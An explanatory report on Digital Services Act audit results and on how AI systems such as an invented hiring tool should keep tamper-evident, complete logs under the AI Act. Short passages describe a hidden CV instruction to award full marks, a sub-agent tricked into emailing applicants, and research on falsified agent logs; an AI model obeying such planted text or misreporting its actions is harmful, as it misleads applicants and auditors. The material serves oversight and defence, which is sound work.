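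The auditors have some support in the Commission's rules, which provide for cases where an auditor cannot reach a conclusion. But an auditor can never rule out that someone else holds contrary evidence. Reasonable assurance does not require certainty, so an honest opinion would not become improper if someone later disagreed with it. FTI's audit also shows that the work can be done.

When an auditor gives no conclusion, years can pass before outside findings are published. KPMG's September 2024 report gave no conclusion on TikTok's risk assessment and mitigation. The Commission published preliminary findings on TikTok's *For You* feed in November 2026, more than two years later. According to Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission found that TikTok had not properly assessed or reduced the risk that its recommender system would show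 people one video after another about sadness, isolation or body image. An audit in 2024 might have missed this too, but the public could at least have seen what the auditor had tested.

### How auditors tested the same duty differently

Where auditors did reach conclusions, they often relied on very different tests. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026), presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It covered duties outside Articles 34 and 35, chosen because an auditor cannot verify them from documents alone.

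| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the service recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change of settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not confirm that the settings had worked all year |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, but gave no method or error rate | Accepted the age that users had stated | Did not examine how TikTok determines age, because of a Commission investigation |
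| Target no ads by sensitive data, such as health or political opinions | Checked that advertisers could not select such categories | Relied on advertisers' contractual responsibility for their data | Tested whether TikTok blocked ads with forbidden keywords |

EY audited three of the four services but used different tests for YouTube and for Meta's platforms, so differences between audit firms do not fully explain the variation. The two Meta reports were nearly identical, although Facebook and Instagram have different users. None of the tests in the last row would detect an advertiser who reached people with diabetes by targeting an interest in sugar-free recipes.

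Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok got worse conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while YouTube and Meta got positive ones on evidence that was no stronger. If that pattern held more widely, platforms would benefit when their auditors were vague about their evidence. But four reports are too few to establish the pattern, and the researchers could read only the public versions, so confidential annexes may describe some of the missing methods. The DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* similarly compared how eight platforms let influencers declare paid promotion, and found that auditors had passed all eight even though they differed in how strictly they tested and how they understood the duty.

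Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors create simulated users and record what the algorithm shows them. To test the rule on advertising to minors, for example, an auditor could set up accounts for 15-year-olds and adults with the same interests and compare the ads they receive. Auditors would then not have to rely on what a platform says about its algorithm, which can be wrong. Earlier research cited in the paper found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. However, simulated users may not behave like real teenagers.

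### The second year

The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 services. Temu and XNXX, which also had to be audited, had not published reports by December. KPMG counted the results in two ways, by duty and by service, and they give opposite impressions:

| Result | Conclusions on duties, first year | Conclusions on duties, second year | Overall opinions on services, first year | Overall opinions on services, second year |
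|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 11% | 6% | 16 | 19 |
| No opinion | Not counted | Not counted | 2 | 2 |

Most services failed overall, even though auditors were satisfied with most of what they checked, because one breach is enough for a negative opinion. If a service had 75 duties, as X did, and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of the service having no negative conclusions would be 0.94^75, or about 1 per cent.

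The improvement in the conclusions on duties is uncertain. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026), written by three KPMG employees, describes the change as a measurable improvement in compliance. KPMG carries out some of these audits, including TikTok's in the first year, so it has an interest in showing that they work. The percentages also leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. When BDO declined to assess the two systemic-risk duties that X had failed, two negative conclusions dropped out of the count without any evidence that X had fixed the problems. Four of the services were new in the second year, which makes the two averages harder to compare.

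The results for individual services need similar care. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first year and the highest share in the second. Its auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every duty within the article, so a single failure could count several times.

Services got positive conclusions on Articles 34 and 35 much less often than average. The share was 32 per cent for the yearly risk assessment, 41 per cent for the factors it must consider and 30 per cent for mitigation. Few conclusions were negative, between 5 and 9 per cent for each duty, but about 18 per cent of services got no conclusion, and most of the rest got comments. However, 87 per cent got a positive conclusion for keeping the supporting documents, which an auditor can check by asking for the files. KPMG attributes the large number of comments to how broad and subjective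 the two articles are, and sees a need for more guidance.

Recommender systems seemed to improve most. In the first year, between 13 and 25 per cent of audit conclusions on the duties in Articles 27 and 38 were negative, and in the second year none were. However, these articles require a platform to explain its recommendations and offer an alternative that does not use profiling. A platform can do both and still recommend harmful videos, a risk that Articles 34 and 35 cover.

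### The third year so far

*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reviewed the third round of reports on 1 December 2026, while companies were still publishing them, so there is no full count yet. Most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. In 2024, X rejected FTI's criticism of its age checks partly because those guidelines did not yet exist. Auditors now have a published benchmark for this duty, though it is not legally binding.

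FTI now audits Pornhub, which refuses to verify every visitor's age, arguing that this would threaten adults' privacy and drive people to less safe sites. FTI rejected that argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row. This shows that an auditor can fail a client on a central duty and still be hired again, but also that a negative conclusion does not force a company to change.

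Generative AI now appears throughout the risk assessments, whereas a year earlier most companies had called AI an emerging threat. Google added the risks that people will turn to AI when thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. X acknowledged that AI makes fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly described the danger as coming from images made elsewhere. The Commission is investigating whether X's own chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. An auditor who compared X's assessment with known incidents, rather than only checking that it mentions such images, would ask why X had paid so little attention to its own product.

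## What a system should record while it runs

A dated log of every change to X's algorithms, and the reason for each, would have let FTI Consulting verify whether X had acted on the risks it identified. A provider can't record an event after it has passed, so it has to work out before launch what a later reviewer will want to know.

### From questions to fields

Engineers tend to log what helps them repair software, such as error messages and response times. An auditor of the invented hiring tool would have other questions, and the provider must log the events and details needed to answer each one.

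| Reviewer's question | Event to log | Fields |
|---|---|---|
| Which version produced this ranking? | Every new release or change of settings | Versions of the model, filter and settings; time; who approved the change |
| What text did the model receive? | Every conversion of a CV | Original file, converted text, conversion errors |
| By how much did this person miss the top tenth? | Every ranking | Score, rank, cut-off, result of the licence filter |
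| Did anyone review the result? | Every time a recruiter opens, accepts or rejects an application | Recruiter's code, time, decision, reason |
| Is the measure against career-gap bias working? | Every random check of a low-ranked application | Length of the gap, recruiter's judgement |

The last question comes from the provider's own risk register. CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, a draft of the international standard on AI logging, requires providers to consider risk when they decide which events the system should detect, which of those are relevant, and which relevant ones it should log. The draft groups the triggers for a log entry under normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For the hiring tool, these could be an unreadable CV, a monthly test that finds a shift in scores, and a recruiter who overrides a ranking.

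According to the draft's introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running. If the hiring tool's provider realises in June that it should have logged whether each CV was a translation, it can add the field from then on, but the entries from January to May will lack it. If it has kept the original CVs, it can fill in the missing field. This is the main argument for storing raw inputs as well as selected fields, but storing them conflicts directly with privacy.

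### One log entry

In this invented entry, the tool ranks an applicant for a nursing job at a hospital in Rotterdam.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Application | Code 48213, job 1907 |
| Time of ranking | 14 March 2028, 09:26:41, one hour ahead of UTC |
| Version | Release 3.2, language model version 7, settings of 1 March |
| Input | References to the stored CV and the converted text |
| Data withheld from the model | Career gap of 31 months |
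| Licence filter | Licence recognised, application passed |
| Output | Score 71.8, rank 57 of 400 |
| Threshold | Top 40, lowest score 74.2 |
| Human action | 16 March, 11:05: recruiter 12 opened the application in a random check and marked the applicant as qualified |
| Override | Invited to interview despite the rank; reason given: "eight years on a surgical ward" |

The provider had listed this event in its risk register as a sign that its forecast was wrong. One case proves little, but a reviewer could compare how often recruiters disagree with the tool about people with career gaps and about people without them.

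The recruiter acted two days after the tool produced the ranking. The software should therefore save the action as a new entry with the same application code and leave the original unchanged, so that a reviewer can see what the recruiter knew at the time. Each entry also needs a time zone, because 09:26 in Rotterdam is usually six hours earlier than 09:26 in New York. A rank depends on the other applicants too, so the provider must keep all 400 scores so that anyone can check that this person came 57th.

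A log should also show when an expected action did not happen. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft European standard on logging, defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. If the hospital's recruiters skip their random checks for a month, a log of completed checks will contain nothing for that month, and a reviewer might conclude that no check was due. The software can avoid this by logging each check when it falls due and again when somebody completes it.

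### What Article 12 requires

The AI Act's record-keeping rule, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects its compliance or a change to its intended purpose. They must also be relevant to the provider's monitoring of the system after sale and the deployer's monitoring of it in use.

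Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The system must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database against which it checked the input
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result.

With these minimum records, an investigator could re-examine the image behind a false match and find out who approved the match. The records are much less useful for investigating missed matches, because the system need not keep images that matched nobody.

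There is no such list for the hiring tool. The level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the provider decides whether to log ranks, cut-offs or recruiters' decisions. The three purposes also do not include helping a rejected applicant challenge a decision, though a log designed to reveal risks to fundamental rights should contain much of what the applicant would need.

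### How long to keep the log

The AI Act requires both providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, to the extent that the logs are under their control. The requirement for providers is in Article 19, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The requirement for deployers is in Article 26(6), according to *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of the Act as amended in July 2026. Article 26(6) does not set a longer minimum for public authorities. Banks and other financial institutions that must keep records under EU financial law include the logs in those records.

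Both articles require logs to be kept for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and six months is only the minimum. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can provide for a different period. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, advises keeping logs only for legally mandated periods, which a reader might wrongly take to mean deleting them after six months. The copy of Article 19 gives an outdated start date for the duty, August 2026. The current date for systems such as hiring tools is December 2027, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* states.

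Six months would be too short a time to keep the invented tool's log. An auditor who arrived at the end of the year would find entries for only about 100,000 of the 200,000 applications. The loss would matter most for the random checks. If the provider's forecast were right, 8,200 of the 10,000 qualified applicants with a long career gap would fall outside the top tenth. Recruiters check 1 per cent of low-ranked applications, so they would check about 82 from this group in a year, and only about 41 of those would still be in the log.

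The draft prEN 18229-1 would make how long a provider keeps logs depend on the type of harm. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to keep the log until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. A missed interview may well count as irreversible, since the employer has usually filled the job by the time anyone notices a pattern. The provider would then have to estimate how long a pattern takes to emerge, probably more than a year for the career-gap risk.

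### Two unfinished standards

Neither logging standard was final by early December 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European standard, prEN 18229-1, the public enquiry. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still labels the international standard a final draft, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still lists the German version as a project. CEN plans to publish the European standard at the end of May 2027, about six months before the logging duties begin for hiring tools.

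The two standards are meant to work together. According to Smith, the international standard supplies the technical method, while the European one adapts it to the AI Act and is the one intended to give a presumption of compliance. A provider still could not ignore the international standard, because prEN 18229-1 incorporates it by reference.

ISO/IEC 24970 gives much more practical detail than Article 12. According to its 2025 draft, a log entry can include a timestamp, the component that generated it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. According to VDE's summary of the draft, the log must also cover how the system handled an error, including failed attempts, fallbacks and whether anyone told the user. For the hiring tool, such a log would show whether a CV that failed to convert went to a recruiter or got a low score.

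The draft also requires technical documentation that explains and justifies the criteria for choosing events, the accuracy of timestamps, and the limits due to privacy or storage. The documentation must state what happens if the log's memory fills up. A hiring tool could stop ranking applicants until there was space, but a system that monitors a patient's breathing would have to keep working without a complete log.

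The European draft adds a stricter definition of traceability. A regulator or provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system operated as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. This test is useful, but a release that ranked people with career gaps too low from its first day would pass it. To catch that fault, an auditor has to rely on other parts of the draft, which cover events that help analyse hazardous situations.

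Both texts therefore give an auditor more to check than the Act does. The auditor can ask for the written criteria and compare them with the risk register. If the register lists career gaps and the log has no field for them, the provider has not followed its own analysis. The auditor has weaker grounds to object when a risk is missing from both the register and the log.

### Language models and agents

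A language model receives the CV along with the provider's standing instructions, the employer's settings, the job description and any documents that the software retrieves and adds to the prompt. The log should preserve the exact text the model received and label the source of each part. Otherwise an instruction hidden in a CV, such as one to award full marks, might appear to come from the employer.

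An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps with software tools. The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 has no separate clause on agents. It does cover their main elements in general terms, because its possible sources of log entries include communication between an AI system and its components, use of external data, and decisions that one AI system hands to another.

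Suppose the invented provider adds an agent that checks foreign nursing licences. The agent searches a national register for an applicant but leaves out the accent in her surname, finds no match and reports that the licence is invalid. If the log contains only that conclusion, a reviewer cannot tell whether the licence had expired, the register was wrong or the search was faulty. The log should contain every tool call, with the tool's name and version, the exact query, the reply and any error. It should also contain a copy of the page the agent retrieved, since the register may change later.

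*Permissions* need their own entries. The agent might have permission to read the register and draft an email to the applicant, but not to send it. The log should show who granted each permission, when it started and ended, and which attempts the software blocked. A blocked attempt to send an email causes no harm, but the provider can learn from it that the restriction was needed.

Some agents delegate work to sub-agents, which are instances of a model with narrower tasks. If five of them search different registers at once, timestamps alone won't show which task each search belonged to. The log should therefore give each sub-agent its own identifier and record which agent started it, the instructions it received, its permissions and the result it returned. Permissions matter because a sub-agent that only needs to read a CV might inherit the right to contact applicants, and an instruction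 hidden in the CV could then cause it to send an email.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer, but this text is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If the tool uses a language model, the provider should save the tool's outputs, because running the same CV through it again may produce a different score. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Saving the "seed", the number that starts the random sequence, makes it possible to repeat the same draws.

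Removing the randomness, so that the software always picks the most probable token, does not always solve the problem. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the type of chip or on how many requests a server handles together. The difference is normally harmless, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks, and every later token is then based on a different text.

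Changes outside the model can have larger effects. The supplier may have updated the model, or the licence register may have a new search page. To limit all these differences, the provider should save:

- the full prompt and every retrieved document
- the exact model version, the sampling settings and the seed
- the versions of the surrounding software and, where possible, the type of hardware
- every reply from a tool, so that a rerun can use the saved reply instead of a new one.

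The provider in this example may be unable to keep the seed or hardware constant for its licensed model, and the supplier may withdraw version 7. The log must therefore include the original output, whatever else the provider saves. Reruns are still useful for testing how stable the output is. If the nurse ranks in the top 40 in nine of 20 reruns with the saved inputs, her original rank of 57 depended largely on chance.

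### Storage

The cost of storage depends mainly on whether the provider keeps documents and repeated prompts. Suppose a short entry takes 2 kilobytes (KB), a CV with its converted text takes 310 KB, and an agent takes 40 steps per application, each adding 5 KB of text. Agents usually send the whole accumulated text back to the model at every step. A log that saves the full prompt each time will then hold

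5 KB × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 5 KB × 820 = 4,100 KB

for each application. Saving only the new text at each step takes 40 × 5 = 200 KB. For *n* steps of equal size, the full version is (n + 1)/2 times as large.

| What the provider keeps | Per application | Per year, for 200,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Short entry | 2 KB | 0.4 GB |
| Short entry, CV and converted text | 312 KB | 62.4 GB |
| Agent's steps, new text only | 200 KB | 40 GB |
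| Agent's steps, full prompt each time | 4,100 KB | 820 GB |

At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month, storing 820 GB would cost about $16 a month. The price of disk space would hardly justify a sparse log for a provider of this kind, although backups, security and staff to review the entries would cost more. By contrast, a video camera that produces 5 megabits per second fills 54 GB a day, so 1,000 cameras would fill nearly 10,000 terabytes in six months. A city that ran such a system would have a strong practical reason to keep only the images that led to a match.

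Where full logging is too expensive or slows the system down, the provider can keep short entries for everything and full detail for a sample. Random sampling alone can miss rare faults. If the provider kept full detail for a random 1 per cent of applications, a fault that affected 200 people a year would appear in two detailed records on average, with about a 13 per cent chance (0.99^200) of appearing in none. It would be safer to also keep full detail for every error, override and complaint. The provider can also record more detail temporarily, and the ISO/IEC 24970 draft gives the example of logging more often during a cyberattack.

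### Privacy and retention

The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. An auditor would like the reverse, since nobody knows in advance which details will matter. The provider can reconcile the two to some extent by treating each kind of data separately. This schedule for the invented tool is one possibility:

| Data | Kept for | What nobody can check after deletion |
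|---|---|---|
| CVs, converted text and full prompts | 15 months, enough for a yearly audit | Whether the conversion program dropped employment dates |
| Scores, ranks, career gaps and recruiters' decisions, under codes instead of names | Three years | Whether a particular group ranked too low in a new comparison |
| Monthly totals for large groups | Indefinitely | Not applicable |

Replacing names with codes reduces the damage from a leak, but the coded entries remain personal data as long as somebody can link them to a person. The provider should keep the key that matches codes to names separate from the records and give the auditor access to it only when a question requires it. The provider can also record less revealing facts, for example the length of a career gap but not the illness that caused it. If an applicant complains, the provider should be able to suspend deletion of that person's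 records.

Deleting the wrong field can do more harm than good, so a provider that cites privacy as its reason for omitting a field, such as the length of career gaps, should name the risk it can no longer monitor.

Recruiters have privacy interests too. Recording the time a recruiter spends on each application would help an auditor tell a real review from automatic approval, but managers could use these times to monitor staff. The employer could give the auditor the times with codes in place of names and keep them from line managers. Or it could record only whether the recruiter opened the application, which is less intrusive but would not show how carefully they read it.

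### Trade secrets and divided records

The most revealing parts of a log can also be the most commercially valuable. The provider's standing instructions to the system may contain months of work on how to judge a CV, and an employer who received them could pass them to a competitor. The provider can instead put a version number in each log entry and store the text in a restricted archive, where an auditor can read it on the provider's premises. This works only if the provider keeps the archived text for as long as the log, because a version number is useless without the text it refers to.

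VDE describes conditions that the international draft sets for giving logs to third parties. The recipient must have permission, store the data securely, keep it confidential and delete it when it is no longer needed. An audit agreement can include the same terms. They protect the auditee but could also give it a pretext for delay, so the agreement should settle them before the audit begins.

Often no single organisation has the whole record. The provider of the invented tool holds the scores, each employer's recruitment software holds the interviews and hiring decisions, and the model's supplier may hold technical details of each request. Articles 19 and 26 apply only to logs that an organisation controls, so the provider and the employer could both comply without either having enough records to explain why an applicant was rejected.

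Contracts can close part of this gap. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider and the suppliers of its components to specify in writing what information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The provider could use this agreement to get the model's exact version number and advance notice of updates. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model. Article 25 expressly protects trade secrets in some other dealings between companies but not in these agreements, where general trade-secret law would still apply.

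The provider and the employer can keep records in two main ways. The employer can send recruiters' decisions back to the provider, which creates one complete log but gives the provider more personal data. Or each side can keep its own log, with the same application code in both so that the auditor can join them. Separate logs expose less data, but they need matching clocks and retention periods. If the provider kept its entries for three years and the hospital deleted its own after six months, an auditor who arrived a year later would find the nurse's rank of 57 but not the recruiter's decision to invite her.

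## Testing whether the record is complete and unaltered

Even if the provider and its customers keep matching logs, an auditor receives each log from the organisation that wrote it. Suppose the hiring tool ranks a nurse 57th, outside the top 40, and she complains. An engineer with access to the provider's database could change 57 to 37, or delete the entry. The auditor therefore has to find out whether anyone altered the log after the software wrote it. The log's coverage, meaning how much of what happened it contains, is a separate matter.

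### Why careful reading is not enough

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers can spot a falsified log. They copied 115 logs of AI coding agents and made one careful alteration to each copy. The best of three language models recognised 49 per cent of the altered copies and wrongly suspected 5 per cent of the originals. Another recognised 85 per cent but also wrongly suspected 42 per cent of the originals. Panels of three human readers recognised 37 per cent of the altered copies.

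Logs can also mislead by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents, left some of the model's tool calls out of its logs in 19 of 28 runs. When a reply contained several tool calls, the program rejected it and logged neither the reply nor the rejection, so the logs looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 programs for running agents and found none whose log an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it.

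### Hash chains

A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-length number called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces a 32-byte hash. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even one character gives a completely different one. The methods below assume that nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash.

In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it:

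hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *eᵢ* is entry number *i*, and ‖ joins the two pieces of data. The chain starts from a fixed value, *h₀*.

This example uses a toy hash function that starts from 0, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the applicant's rank and keeps the last three digits. The table shows three rankings before and after an engineer changes the nurse's rank and recalculates the hashes.

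| Entry | Original rank | Original hash | Altered rank | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 057 | 37 | 037 |
| 2 | 12 | 779 | 12 | 159 |
| 3 | 203 | 352 | 203 | 132 |

If the engineer changes only the rank, the stored hash, 057, no longer matches the first entry, and anyone who repeats the calculation will notice. If the engineer also replaces all three hashes, the log is consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 352, could tell that the log had changed.

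A chain also doesn't show whether entries are missing from its end. If the engineer deletes the third entry, the remaining two still form a valid chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) reports this problem in a service that decides whether AI agents may use particular tools and logs each decision. In one test, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, the log lost seven decisions that the service had already sent out, yet every chain passed its check. The auditor therefore needs to get the latest hash and the number of entries from somewhere other than the log.

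### Merkle trees

To check an early entry against the final hash of a chain, an auditor has to work through every later entry. A Merkle tree makes the check much faster. For four entries, A to D, the software hashes each one, then hashes A's and B's hashes together and does the same for C and D. It hashes those two results together to get the root hash, which changes if any entry changes.

To prove that C belongs to the tree, the provider supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with D's hash, combines that with the hash for A and B, and compares the outcome with the root.

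Each extra layer doubles the number of entries a tree can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Eighteen layers hold up to 262,144 entries, so a proof for the invented tool's 200,000 records takes at most 18 hashes of 32 bytes, or 576 bytes. The saving grows with the size of the log. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that, for 80 million entries, its tree needed a proof of 3 kilobytes, where a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

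The auditor can check the nurse's entry this way without seeing anyone else's. But the provider should add a random value to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise someone who received the hash of a short neighbouring entry could guess its contents by trying every likely rank.

The log's root changes as entries are added. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes a second kind of proof, which shows that an older tree forms the unchanged beginning of a newer one. For a log of 200,000 entries, this proof needs at most 19 hashes. An auditor who kept the root from 1 March could use it with such a proof in December to confirm that nobody had altered the entries it covers.

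Tamper evidence is also compatible with deleting personal data. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a design in which the chain covers decisions and hashes of the sensitive content, but not the content itself. The hiring tool's provider could erase a CV after 15 months and the chain would still verify.

### Who should hold the root hash

A company that controls its own storage can alter an entry and recalculate every hash that depends on it, a limit that *AuditWeave* (2026) acknowledges in its design. Copying the log to another of the company's servers doesn't solve this because, as *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, readers still have to trust the operator. The company therefore has to send the root to an outside party, such as the auditor or a timestamping service, before it has a reason to change anything.

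If the provider sends the root at midnight and the nurse complains at noon about a ranking from that morning, the engineer has twelve hours to rewrite the entry. Sending the root hourly would leave at most one hour.

A dishonest provider could also keep two versions of the log and send one root to the auditor and another to the employers. Laurie and colleagues warn that their method does not prevent this. The recipients can compare the roots they received, or the provider can publish a single root where they will all see it. Somebody also has to request the proofs, because Crosby and Wallach note that tampering can't be detected unless somebody examines the log.

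This protection adds little computing time, storage or expense. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) found that it added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry, and that publishing the roots on a public blockchain cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries. For 200,000 rankings a year, that comes to about ten seconds of computing, 100 megabytes of storage and $4.60. They consider a blockchain worthwhile only if the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral to hold the roots. The hiring tool's provider could email the roots to its auditor instead.

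### False entries and missing entries

None of this shows that an entry was true to begin with. Dai and colleagues made one program falsify its log while writing it. In 14 runs the program left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The program's hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

An intact chain also does not show that the software logged every event. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an agent's signed and chained log lists three emails, while the company's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that it does not log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account.

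Zhao also proves that an auditor cannot establish completeness from the company's own records alone. The hiring tool could have ranked 199,000 applications and logged them all, or ranked 200,000 and logged the same 199,000. The log would be identical in both cases, so an auditor who read only the log and called it complete would be wrong in the second. Signatures and hashes would be identical too, because they cover only what the company entered. Showing that a log is incomplete is much easier, because the auditor needs to find only one missing application.

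### Attested execution

Special hardware can make it harder to write false entries. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's administrator cannot read or change it. In attested execution, the processor also certifies which program is running there. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains the technique for a system that assesses grant applications, a task similar to ranking CVs.

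For the hiring tool, the auditor would first inspect the program that ranks applicants and writes the log, and note its hash. When the provider started the program, the processor would hash the loaded code. The auditor would send the processor a new random number, and the processor would return a signed report containing that number and the hash. The number shows that the report is not an old one, and the processor's manufacturer vouches for the signature. If the two hashes matched, the auditor would know that the inspected program was running. The program could then sign each log entry with a key that never leaves the isolated area.

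The engineer could no longer swap in a version that logged false ranks. But the attestation report identifies the program without showing that it works properly. If the inspected version dropped employment dates from CVs, the attested one would too. The program also could not log applications that never reached it.

Attestation depends on the manufacturer and on the physical security of the machine. According to *TEE Anchor* (2026), researchers in 2025 disclosed two practical attacks that extract secrets through a device placed between a computer's memory and its slot. Such attacks are harder to carry out in a guarded data centre. An auditor should be more cautious if the auditee keeps the machine in its own office, because the auditee then has physical access and may have a motive to tamper with it.

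The technique can also be expensive. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety tests on a small language model in an isolated environment for $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same kind of processor cost $2.61 without isolation, and a graphics processor, the usual hardware for such models, cost $0.12. The researchers expect a version using suitable graphics processors to cost perhaps five times as much as normal. Isolating only the logging program would cost the hiring tool's provider much less, but the program would then record whatever score it received from an unprotected model.

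### Evidence grades and declared scope

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could falsify it without detection:

| Grade | Evidence | Who could still falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own account of what it did | The system itself |
| 1 | Ordinary logs under the company's control | Anyone who controls the company's servers |
| 2 | Signed entries in a Merkle tree whose root an outside party holds | The company, before it commits the entries to the tree |
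| 3 | As grade 2, but from an attested program | Someone who breaks the trusted hardware |

A hash chain that only the provider holds is still grade 1. The evidence for an audit's conclusion has the same grade as the weakest record the conclusion depends on. If the tool's rankings are grade 2 but the hospital keeps recruiters' decisions in an ordinary database, the evidence on whether recruiters reviewed the rankings is grade 1.

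These grades do not measure coverage, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want a separate statement of scope for every record that a conclusion depends on. It should specify whether the observation finished, which population the record came from, and what the company left out and why. For the hiring tool, the statement might specify that the log covers every application that employers received in 2028, except for 1,150 that applicants withdrew before ranking, and that the tool read only the first ten pages of each CV. If a record has no such statement, the auditor may use it to draw conclusions only about the observations it contains.

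The evidence for this rule comes from Certisyn, a company that sells verification services and applied the grades to its own records. Certisyn had made 4,734 observations of 3,413 public web addresses and stored a hash of each result. It had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, its software stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The hash of a partial reading is correct for the bytes that were read, and an outsider could hold it or a processor could attest to it, but it covers only the first part of the page.

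Certisyn also found 298 pages whose hash changed between readings. Of these, 294 had kept the same length, so a check that compared only file sizes would have missed them. These figures are the company's own and concern web pages, so they do not show how often AI logs have similar faults. But they give an auditor reason to ask about size limits and to compare content as well as length.

### Practical tests of coverage

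The most useful test is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps for another purpose. Suppose employers' recruitment software shows 200,000 applications and the tool's log contains 198,600 rankings. Withdrawals account for 1,150 of the difference, which leaves 250 applications missing. If scanned CVs make up 2 per cent of all applications, about five of the 250 should be scans. If 180 are, the conversion program is probably failing on scans without logging the failure, and the missing entries, which looked negligible overall, are concentrated among applicants who sent scans.

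The auditor should match individual application codes, because totals can be equal even when 30 entries are missing and 30 are duplicated. The comparison also has to run in both directions, since financial auditors distinguish completeness (the books contain every event) from occurrence (every event in the books took place). Even a genuine log entry may not show that anyone acted on it. In Shaw's main tests, 4,548 decisions entered the log but reached the agent's software after its two-second deadline. Similarly, a ranking might be in the log even though the recruiter's page timed out before showing it.

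Good comparison records come from someone who has no reason to make them match the log. The language model's supplier may keep a copy of each request, and Dai and colleagues found that one supplier's copies of 708 calls matched their own outside record exactly. If the invented provider charges employers per application, its invoices are also useful, because it would lose money by leaving applications out of them. But if a recruiter pastes a CV into the tool by hand, there may be no second record to compare with the log.

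*Gaps in sequence numbers* are quicker to check. If entry 48,215 follows entry 48,213, number 48,214 is missing, though a failed database operation may have used it up harmlessly. The employer's software should assign the number when an application arrives, because if the tool assigned it only after a successful ranking, an application that crashed the tool would leave no gap. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that numbered messages can reveal a loss in transmission but not which events should have produced a message.

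The auditor can also submit known test cases through an employer's normal website and look for them in the log. If 300 representative applications all appear, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the log omits less than 1 per cent of such applications, provided that the software treats test applications like real ones. The auditor should add separate batches of scans, duplicates and very long CVs, and submit some applications while the provider restarts the database. Shaw tested 13 kinds of failure in this way. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision the service returned, because the service saved each one before answering.

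A clean result means little if the test cannot detect a loss. Shaw used the deliberately weakened database to check whether the test could do so. The hiring tool's auditor could delete ten entries from a copy of the log and see whether the comparison detects the deletions.

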